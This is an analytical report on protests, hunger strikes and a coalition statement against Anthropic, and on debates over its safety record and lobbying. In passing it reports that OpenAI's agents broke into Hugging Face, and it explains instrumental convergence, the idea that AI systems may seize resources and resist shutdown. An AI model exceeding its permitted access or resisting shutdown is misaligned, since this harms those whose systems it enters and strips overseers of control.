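Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, was the first to go on hunger strike, in September 2025. He consumed only vitamins and electrolytes and delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

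His protest inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet to start another outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, SF Standard (2025) reported. Sheremet continued, but he had also stopped by the time Reichstadter did.

Trazzi wanted DeepMind to say publicly that it would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to. This was a much smaller request than Reichstadter's, and it took account of the argument that a careful company cannot stop alone. But the other companies were very unlikely to agree unless the American government made them. One safety advocate therefore thought Trazzi should have asked DeepMind to lobby for a law that made every company stop.

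Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) notes that several news outlets covered the strikes but that neither company responded. In his closing statement, Reichstadter called AI development a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" and accused "corrupt and inept governments" of protecting it.

### A march and a second fast

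On 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). They carried a "Stop the AI Race" banner and a "Pause AI" sign. Another banner read "AI is not inevitable", which is how advocates of a halt answer Anthropic's founding argument.

Reichstadter held another hunger strike in September 2026, this time at City Hall. Taking his complaint to a government made sense given what he had written about governments a year earlier, but a city has far less power over frontier AI than California or Congress.

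### The blockade of 19 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the day after the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It was a good day to protest because reporters would already be writing about the company.

More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) put the crowd at around a hundred and said it was raining. Many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that some were also worried about an AI bubble. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal.

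Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that dozens of demonstrators sat or stood in the doorway around noon. Private security guards could not persuade them to leave. At about 2:30 p.m., police arrested four people, including Reichstadter. A police lieutenant said the four would be ticketed, given a court date and released, Pho reported. Officers formed a wall in front of the doors, and Stop AI demonstrators kept pacing around the building with their signs.

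The blockade was useful to the protesters as publicity, but it did not hinder the share sale, which went ahead in New York. It lasted about two and a half hours, so it can't have slowed Anthropic's research much either.

A different group protested at the Nasdaq building in Times Square on the same day. Pak (2026), in *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square*, counted several dozen protesters, and the police arrested four who sat down at the entrance. The organizations involved included the climate group Sunrise Movement, New York Communities for Change, and ACT UP, best known for AIDS activism. Speakers talked about AI's environmental harm, its effects on health care, and the American military's use of Anthropic's technology in the war with Iran.

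The New York protesters' economic complaint was that ordinary people's pension funds would buy Anthropic's shares and lose money when the AI bubble burst, while early investors cashed out. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one of the people arrested, who demanded a freeze on "reckless AI development" and no bailout for big technology companies. A halt advocate would welcome the freeze, but the protesters mostly objected to present harms, much as Heidy Khlaaf does when she criticizes the Responsible Scaling Policy. Four of the day's eight arrests had little to do with the fear of extinction.

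### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on Monday 23 November 2026. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) and TechSpot both reported on 27 November that the strike was in its third day, which would put its start on the 25th. But TechSpot was using an update that Callender had given two days earlier, on his third day.

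Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported that Callender had been posting daily updates since 23 November and had called Thanksgiving, the 26th, day 4. The latest report, Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026), was consistent with this, counting 2 December as the tenth day, and found Callender still fasting.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined on the second day, planning to fast for four days. On Thanksgiving several people sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. He has said he could go without food for 40 days or more, which would take him to New Year's Day, and that this "would be bad press for Anthropic".

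Callender says he will stop if any one of eight things happens:

| Condition | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products | Anthropic alone |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty | Anthropic alone |
| Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training | Governments |
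| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the country | The governor or the president |
| Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers anywhere |
| He decides his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition | Callender |
| His health deteriorates past limits he has set | Nobody else |
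| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody, one hopes |

Anthropic will certainly refuse to halt its AI work, which is one of the two conditions it could meet alone. Eighty percent of the proceeds of its share sale would be about $65 billion, an absurd amount to spend on lobbying. Its directors also have a legal duty to consider the stockholders who had just provided the money. A company that stopped all its AI work would soon have little revenue to spend on a treaty.

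The warning would cost very little to produce. Callender wants it to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources and prevent people from shutting them down. It would also tell users how long researchers have been discussing the risk of human extinction and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic has little basis for calling the heading outrageous, because its own prospectus warned investors that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Callender is asking the company to be as frank with its customers, who number about 250 million according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026).

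Anthropic could reply that such a warning is useless to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, and that customers would move to a rival that didn't display one. The first reply is weaker, because users are also voters and could press their governments to act. Callender has partly prepared for the second, as he plans to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agrees to the warning.

However, his conditions for ending the fast fit poorly with his call for Anthropic to "stop doing RSI", so a compromise would be hard to work out. He would stop fasting if the company displayed the warning, even if it kept automating its research, but he would continue if it gave up RSI and kept training models in the ordinary way.

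Anthropic slowed its use of AI to build AI during the strike. On 30 November, Callender's eighth day without food, Amodei announced the company's 14-day waiting periods, which met none of the eight conditions. The strike probably didn't influence the decision, because Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

### How Anthropic and its staff responded

Anthropic has made no known public statement about any of these protests. It did not respond to Reichstadter in 2025 and did not immediately answer Davis when he asked about Callender.

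Callender says that several Anthropic employees talked to him and were sympathetic, according to InternetUA, which took the story from another news site and doesn't name the employees. The claim is believable, since Anthropic staff had publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. But Callender said the same about people he took to be connected with a16z, an investment firm that has campaigned against strict AI regulation. Most people are polite to a hunger striker, so such sympathy is weak evidence that he has changed their minds.

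The company's silence is defensible as policy, because giving one hunger striker what he wanted would give others a reason to risk their health in the same way. But the company also hasn't discussed the proposed warning on its merits, which it could do without negotiating with Callender.

### Why the protesters chose Anthropic

OpenAI and Google are also building frontier AI, and OpenAI's agents carried out the attack that Callender wants Anthropic to tell its users about. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, one of the people who blocked the doors on 19 November, said she went to Anthropic because it was the company "closest to achieving recursive self-improvement", Focal News reported. She may be right, but the public evidence is not enough to tell.

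In the 2025 LessWrong thread *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, a commenter suggested other reasons for choosing Anthropic. Activists had already got into trouble at OpenAI by chaining themselves to its premises, and guards there would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner. Amodei had also warned publicly about AI's dangers, which made it easier to hold him to his own words. Above all, many Anthropic employees cared about safety, so a hunger strike at the entrance would cause more argument inside the company than elsewhere. The commenter believed that such employees had been one of the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, along with Amazon, a major investor.

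This is a sensible way to choose a target, but it draws hunger strikers to companies that admit the danger and hire people who worry about it, rather than to companies that say nothing. Some executives may notice this and decide to say less. Protesters can reduce the problem by going to every company, as the July marchers did.

The reasoning about employees also assumes that they need to hear how serious the danger is. Evan Hubinger and several of his colleagues have already said publicly that it is serious, and they have stayed at Anthropic. Callender's hunger strike shows how strongly he disagrees, but employees can't learn from it what would happen if Anthropic stopped and OpenAI did not. The protests may have more effect on employees who share Hubinger's fear but no longer think about it day to day.

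### Whether drastic tactics help

PauseAI and Stop AI both want frontier development to stop, but they disagree about breaking the law. PauseAI keeps its protests legal and tries to win over politicians and the public. Stop AI practises nonviolent civil disobedience, in which its members block doors and accept arrest.

Thomas Sorgen defended the November blockade as "nonviolent direct action at the location of the crime". The argument depends on urgency. If a company may be about to lose control of something that could kill everyone, waiting for Congress seems reckless, and a ticket from the San Francisco police is trivial.

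Another argument concerns credibility. Pho writes of a gap between safety advocates' urgency and their openness to drastic measures. An outsider who hears someone say that AI may soon kill everyone, then sees that person go back to writing blog posts, might reasonably wonder how much of it they believe, a doubt that does not apply to Callender.

A person who thinks the danger is enormous has more reason to choose a tactic that works, and a dramatic tactic may not. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, said at the time of the blockade that the next step was for governments to forbid companies from developing technology that they themselves call dangerous. Blocking a door doesn't obviously bring such a ban closer, and it could even delay one if legislators come to associate the cause with people the police have to drag away.

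Sociologists call this uncertainty the radical flank effect. A disruptive group can make its moderate allies look reasonable by comparison and so get them a hearing, or it can make the whole movement look extreme. PauseAI's caution makes sense if the second outcome is more likely, since its plan for a treaty depends on governments taking it seriously. Stop AI has the better case if politicians would otherwise ignore both groups. Opinion polls taken before and after a well-publicized blockade would give some evidence of which group is right.

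Safety advocates have argued most about hunger strikes, which are usually legal but risk the striker's life. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of them discuss strategy, one commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* wrote in 2025 that a hunger strike can attract public attention and coerce its target. Reichstadter, the striker, plainly could not coerce Anthropic, and the commenter thought he would not attract much attention either, because AI safety was not about to become a major public issue and Anthropic was not even the most famous company neglecting it. The commenter thought the strike would mostly reach people who already agreed, and might really serve to prove Reichstadter's loyalty to the movement's radicals.

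The commenter was right about coercion but underestimated how much attention the strikes would get. Reichstadter's strike received international coverage, and Callender's reached readers as far away as Ukraine. By late 2026 AI risk had become a much bigger public issue, though hunger strikes probably had little to do with that. Coxon drew enormous attention by resigning, which required him to give up only a job and some shares.

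Another critic, writing in *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, asked how a hunger strike could work if the striker announces that he will stop before doing himself serious harm. Traditionally, the critic argued, the target gives way because it doesn't want to watch someone die or be blamed for it. Somebody answered that the strike was never meant to change company policy by itself. They said that a person who suffers on purpose makes others wonder why, and that some of them will look at the arguments.

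That answer fits Callender reasonably well. He has set limits on how far his health may decline, so Anthropic knows it can wait, and his best hope is that passers-by and reporters will become curious. He could put more pressure on the company by removing those limits, but he would be risking his life on a theory of protest that many people who share his fears think is mistaken. Some of them want the movement to firmly discourage such sacrifices, because they think anyone planning one has probably misjudged what it would achieve.

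## The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before the blockade at Anthropic's headquarters, scientists, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence attack on the company. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI despite the company's own warnings that people could lose control of such systems and that the technology could give a few people too much power. The statement also says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, yet has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to resist the company's "reckless attempt to amass power", which it says Anthropic justifies as serving everyone's good.

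The organisers timed the statement for Anthropic's share sale. This got them publicity, but it was late for changing investors' minds, because Anthropic had filed its prospectus more than three weeks earlier and trading began the next day. Nolan reported that shortly before trading opened, Daniela Amodei gave a speech at the Nasdaq stressing the company's "safety-first" culture. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion by the close, so the statement evidently did not deter many buyers.

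### Who organised it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) understated its role in the statement. In its announcement that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had "joined a rare coalition". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS had led the statement. The contact addresses on the statement's website also belong to CAIS. This is a small matter, but a group that accuses a company of misleading branding should have been more exact about who assembled the coalition.

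Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported more than 1,000 by 24 November. Anyone can sign on the website after confirming an email address, so the total mostly measures publicity. The site displays about ninety names, which are more informative than the total.

On the day of publication, the Future of Life Institute quoted an ending that differs from the one on the website. In the institute's version, the signers wanted to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". Constantin's report from the next day matches the website. The institute was probably quoting an earlier draft, but neither it nor CAIS appears to have explained the difference. The institute's version comes closer to making a demand. A safety advocate who welcomed Anthropic's help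 with the Massachusetts bill could sign the published text but might hesitate to call for curbing the company's political influence.

### What the signers want

Most of the prominent signers have not said which part of the statement persuaded them, so the last column of this table is inferred from their known aims.

| Group | Examples | What they want from AI policy | What they could endorse for their own reasons |
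|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers and halt advocates | Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT; Nate Soares of MIRI; Holly Elmore of PauseAI US | Strict limits on frontier AI, or a halt | Anthropic is racing, has weakened its pledges and wants rules that are too weak |
| Open-source advocates | Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face; Joseph Jacks of OSS Capital | Models that anyone can download and change | Anthropic wants rules that would burden open models, and is amassing power |
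| AI ethicists | Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence; Émile Torres | Action on the harm AI already does | Anthropic's "safety branding" hides that harm |
| Accelerationists | Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc | Faster development and few rules | Anthropic wants rules that hold back its competitors |
| Writers and their representatives | Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild; the novelist Joanne Harris | Consent and payment when companies train AI on their work | Anthropic's good reputation is undeserved |
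| Scholars from other fields | The psychologist Steven Pinker; the economist Oliver Hart; the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig; the mathematician Peter Scholze | No shared programme | Anthropic's conduct does not match its warnings, and no company should have so much power |

The statement's careful wording made this coalition possible. Its first sentence attributes the warning about AI escaping human control to Anthropic, so signers don't have to believe it themselves. Pinker has dismissed predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, but he could still think that a company that takes them seriously should not be racing.

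"Self-serving regulation" can be read in even more ways. Soares can take it to mean rules too weak to restrain Anthropic, and Verdon can take it to mean rules heavy enough to keep smaller companies from catching up. Wolf's company hosts models for anyone to download, so he might be thinking of laws that make it riskier to release a model openly. Soares and Verdon could both sign the same sentence about Anthropic's lobbying even though a law strict enough for Soares would appal Verdon.

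The signers also demand very little. They don't ask for a law, a halt or a boycott, any of which would have driven away part of the coalition.

Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, presented the coalition's breadth as a strength. Constantin quotes him as saying that the signers seldom agree but all see a threat in any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The breadth does help his case, because the complaint cannot be a cover for one faction's programme. But two signers who read a phrase in opposite ways are not endorsing the same claim. Some signers also have a business interest in Anthropic's reputation. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded its competitor xAI and now runs another AI company.

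### The three charges

CAIS supported the statement with three charges, which contain a good deal of documented fact and some interpretation.

The MisAnthropic Statement says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (RSI) while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. The company's own essays and share filings show that it does both. But it also warned investors in its prospectus, which contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The statement's claim that Anthropic races to build RSI "first" goes further than the evidence, because nobody outside the companies can compare its progress with OpenAI's and Google's.

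CAIS also says that Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This is the best documented of the charges, though two narrow commitments to delay survive. The statement's word "quietly" is unfair here, since Anthropic published the new policy and its chief science officer discussed it with TIME. The word better describes Anthropic's change in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard about a week before having to meet it.

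The effects of the retreat are open to interpretation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster pace gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again. That is plausible, and Anthropic's rivals have also retreated. But they faced the same competition as Anthropic and might have retreated without its example.

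An AI ethicist would interpret the same change differently. Heidy Khlaaf, who is not among the prominent signers, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer helped the company. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she calls the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". The article mentions that criminals had already misused Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. On this view, Anthropic had been promising to prevent distant disasters while its product was already helping criminals. CAIS would not frame it this way, because its main concern is distant disasters.

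The last charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. It did so with California's SB 1047, and the federal draft that leaked in October would have overridden several state laws. But CAIS's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047 and told the public in August 2024 that the amended bill still protected them. This doesn't refute CAIS, since a sponsor has to defend the compromise it needs, but the complaint does sound harsher than what CAIS's allies said at the time. The charge also omits Anthropic's support for the Illinois audits and the Massachusetts reviews. Anthropic's requests alone can't show whether its motives were "self-serving."

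The accusation that Anthropic is trying to "amass power" is also mostly interpretation. Law360 notes the company's warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers, but that concerns who controls Anthropic. The signers would need evidence of intent to show that Anthropic's leaders want power over everybody else, and the sentence contains none.

### Hendrycks's claim about silent supporters

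Hendrycks claims that some safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing funding or relationships. The claim rests on his account alone and is hard to check, because the same fears that kept a group from signing would also keep it from confirming that it agreed.

There are reasons to believe him. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic, have been among the biggest donors to AI safety work. METR has admitted that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes them for redacting its reports. Neither fact shows that anyone threatened a group over the statement, but a group can be careful around its donors without being threatened.

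But there are other reasons not to sign. The prominent signers include nobody from Encode or the Secure AI Project, which supported the Massachusetts proposal alongside Anthropic. Encode's general counsel had been publicly furious about Anthropic's federal draft only a month earlier, so fear is unlikely to explain his absence. Other groups may have disagreed with the text. Hendrycks's claim would be much stronger if he could persuade even one of the silent groups to explain its reasons anonymously to a reporter.

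### Why single out Anthropic?

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. When Nolan asked about Anthropic's critics more generally, a spokesperson said the company had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision.

The company's defenders also argue, more pointedly, that its rivals are worse. The organisers anticipated this argument in the website's introduction, where they say that those rivals are racing too, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and profits from that reputation.

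Elmore makes the same argument more fiercely in *Anthropic delenda est*, calling Anthropic perhaps the "most insidious" AI company. Elmore argues that all the companies do harm by trying to build superintelligence, but Anthropic has also spread the idea that it can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. If Elmore is right, Anthropic's reputation makes the public and the government less willing to stop the race. But its leaders have also done a great deal to alarm people about AI, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

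A more practical reason is that legislators may assume Anthropic speaks for safety advocates. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the company is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". A congressional office will expect safety advocates to ask for more than a weak bill proposed by OpenAI, but if Anthropic proposes the bill, the office might think it has already heard from them. Safety advocates therefore have good reason to distance themselves from Anthropic in public, even if they think it is the most careful AI company.

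The statement could still do some harm. A customer it persuaded to switch chatbots would probably move to a company that outside graders rate lower than Anthropic.

### The AI Safety Index

Those grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is meant to pressure companies by making their safety practices easy to compare. For the summer edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies (Krishan, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). They used 37 indicators (TIC's en la Web, *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+*, 2026). The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

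| Rank | Company | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ |
| 2 | OpenAI | C |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | C |
| 4 | Meta | D+ |
| 5–6 | Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | D range |
| 7 | xAI | F |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F |
| 9 | Mistral | F |

Anthropic came first in every area of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) except risk assessment. The index attributes OpenAI's lead there to its broader set of tests and wider range of outside testers.

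The reviewers also criticized the winner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause. Krishan adds that they singled out Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even that use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

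The grades depend on public data and on what the companies tell the institute, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, so a company that publishes as much as Anthropic has an advantage over an equally careful but secretive one. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves, since they also cover areas such as governance and transparency.

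The institute that published the Index is unlikely to have biased the graders towards Anthropic. Its two leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, both signed the statement, and Tegmark called Anthropic the "most guilty" AI company four months after his institute had ranked it first. He isn't necessarily contradicting the Index, because a company's safety practices are only part of what determines how dangerous it is. Anthropic could have the best practices and still pose the greatest danger if it is further along with RSI than its rivals.

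### Safer than its rivals, or safe?

Anthropic's defenders make a relative claim and the statement makes an absolute one, so both can be true. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

The Index supports both claims. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, an A is worth 4.0 points and a B 3.0. eWeek reports that Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, which puts Anthropic 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI and 0.34 short of a B. Anthropic also came first in existential safety, the area that matters most to CAIS, but Krishan says the industry is flunking it.

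Anthropic tends to defend itself by comparison with other AI companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, it replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, it also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. By then the policy required a delay in only two narrow cases. The comparison has the same limitation as the race to the top, because a company can be safer than its competitors without being safe enough.

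A relative claim is useful to somebody who has to choose between the companies, such as a customer or a researcher with two job offers. It is much less useful to a government deciding whether any of them should go ahead. It doesn't even establish that the world is safer with Anthropic in it. Suppose that five companies each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another, and that a more careful company has a 2% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on what the careful company does to the others:

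| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Five companies at 5% | 22.6% |
| The careful company replaces one of them | 20.2% |
| The careful company joins them | 24.2% |

The careful company makes a catastrophe more likely by joining the others, even though it is less than half as dangerous as any of them. It could make up for this by making its rivals safer. If its example lowered each rival's risk from 5% to about 4.6%, the total risk would return to 22.6%, and any larger reduction would leave the world safer than before the company joined. If it made them hurry instead, the total would rise above 24.2%. The case for Anthropic therefore depends much more on its influence over OpenAI and Google than on how it ranks against them.

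Whether "not safe" is true also depends on which models the signers mean. The Future of Life Institute supports the charge with Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. But Hubinger later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and is worried about much more capable ones that could result from repeated self-improvement, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. By his standards, then, "not safe" exaggerates the extinction risk from the current Claude. It is close to what he has said about where Anthropic is heading, since he thinks the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

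Soares accepts that the relative argument might have some merit. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he writes that he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei's principles for a federal law, published eleven days later, are a partial step towards this.

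Soares also complains that Amodei is evasive. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei talked about Coxon's resignation instead, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Hubinger had answered much the same question directly, saying yes and giving a number.

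## What attacks from both sides show about regulatory capture

Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, signed The MisAnthropic Statement alongside people who want AI development stopped. But accelerationists and their allies had been attacking Anthropic's lobbying for years because they thought the company was asking for too much regulation.

### The charge that Anthropic sells fear

Yann LeCun made an early version of the charge in October 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), he accused Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying" to capture AI regulation. He warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI, and he wanted it to stay open-source. Meta was then releasing its best models for anyone to download, so the rules he feared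 would have hurt his employer.

Two years later, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the charge against Anthropic alone. Replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", Pietsch reported. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

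LeCun returned to the subject that November, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes LeCun's view that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into rules that would shut out open models. The attack was an odd example of this, because the attackers had used Claude, a closed model, and an attack using an open model would have been more useful for frightening legislators about open models.

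In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker made a more personal accusation, saying on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker replied that many people found the story believable because it fitted Amodei's public messages. That may explain why the rumour spread, but it is poor evidence that Amodei said it.

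Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres. If he is right, a strategy of stoking fear would harm Anthropic, which depends on data centres. Amodei thinks the public distrusts AI companies mainly for other reasons, including their failure so far to deliver the benefits they promised.

Sacks's warning about a "DMV for AI" fits his charge of regulatory capture just as badly. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for government approval while China raced ahead. Such queues would do the most harm to companies that often release frontier models, including Anthropic. Sacks could answer that a rich company can survive a delay that would ruin a small one, but that argument holds only if small companies also have to wait for approval.

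### Exemptions, start-ups and open models

Amodei's main answer to the charge of regulatory capture is that the rules Anthropic supports usually don't favor it over smaller competitors. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), published a week after Sacks's attack, pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. In a reply to Baker the following summer, Amodei went further and wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. He cited government tests that are more rigorous for the most capable models, and a form of pacing that would restrain the leaders but leave other companies free to catch up.

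The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 crushes start-ups, but it doesn't cover a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $5 million a year. That is about 1% of this company's revenue, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's, which Kahn put at about $65 billion a year. As a share of revenue, the smaller company's burden is about 130 times larger. Still, a company that wants to compete at the frontier has to spend so much on chips that an extra 1% is unlikely to stop it.

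Amodei also said in 2025 that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. That argument holds for start-ups that build products on Claude, but selling to them gives Anthropic no reason to protect start-ups that train competing models.

He also cited Anthropic's refusal to sell its services to companies under Chinese control as a commercial sacrifice, and Anthropic does lose revenue this way. But in the same statement he argued against letting China buy American chips, and export controls on chips come closer to the popular idea of capture than anything in SB 53. They make it harder for Chinese companies to compete with Anthropic, at no obvious cost to Anthropic. They also have a serious security purpose, and many people with no stake in Anthropic support them.

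Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar problem. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Amodei correctly argues that open models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot revoke access or update the safeguards after release. For the same reason, a rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be easy for Anthropic to follow and impossible for an open developer. SB 1047 avoided the problem by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled.

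A revenue exemption does not solve this problem either. A start-up that builds on another company's open model could be exempt from a law and still suffer if the law led that company to stop releasing models. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models, and he supports testing them only when they are near the frontier. Whether that would be fair depends on what happens when an open model fails the test, which he did not specify.

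Kahn defends regulation by comparing it with food safety laws for restaurants. Large chains probably find it easier to comply with these laws, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the laws. The comparison shows that a rule can favour big companies and still be worth having. It is weak evidence about competition in frontier AI, where a new company needs a supercomputer to enter the market.

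### One post, two readings

In December 2026, Amodei wrote a long post on X about his lobbying. He wanted to persuade a safety advocate that Anthropic had fought for the strongest laws it could get. The post annoyed people on both sides, and some accelerationists called it a grab for power.

Both sides could find evidence in the same passages. An accelerationist sees Amodei's work on SB 1047 as the head of a private company writing California's laws, while a safety advocate sees him writing them too weakly. Amodei also took credit for advancing bills in several states. Sacks would take this as confirmation that Anthropic was behind the state "frenzy" he had complained about. A campaigner who wanted adequate safeguards as well as disclosure would ask why Anthropic had not used that influence to get more.

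Critics on both sides agree that Anthropic has a lot of influence but disagree about which direction it pushes. Amodei may even have overstated that influence, since he had a reason to emphasise how much he had done when defending himself to people who thought it was too little. That emphasis was bound to alarm people who thought he had done too much.

According to the translation in 凤凰网, Amodei was not sure that Anthropic would draft legislative language again. He thought a looser framework might work better, with members of Congress taking parts of it for their own bills. This should worry both groups because, although it would spare Anthropic another embarrassing leak, the public would find it harder to tell which clauses came from the company. The October draft was useful to Anthropic's critics because they could read its exact words.

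### The cases side by side

| Case | What was at stake | What the critics wanted | What Anthropic's choice gained or cost it | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Whether Anthropic would follow the frontier or lead it | Releases that stayed behind the best rival | Gained a leading product; lost some early supporters' trust | It had no policy against leading |
| SB 1047 | When California could punish an unsafe developer | Fines before any harm | Won lighter duties; lost goodwill | Only a compromise could become law |
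| Responsible Scaling Policy | Whether it would stop without adequate safeguards | The original promise to pause | Gained freedom to continue; gave up its best-known promise | Pausing alone would help nobody |
| State bills | Whether laws would require safety or only disclosure | Adequate safeguards and outside audits | Little extra cost in 2025; would accept frequent outside reviews in 2026 | Start with transparency, then go further |
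| Self-improving AI | How fast AI would take over AI research | A halt to this work | Gained faster research; took on a danger it warns about | The whole industry is doing it |
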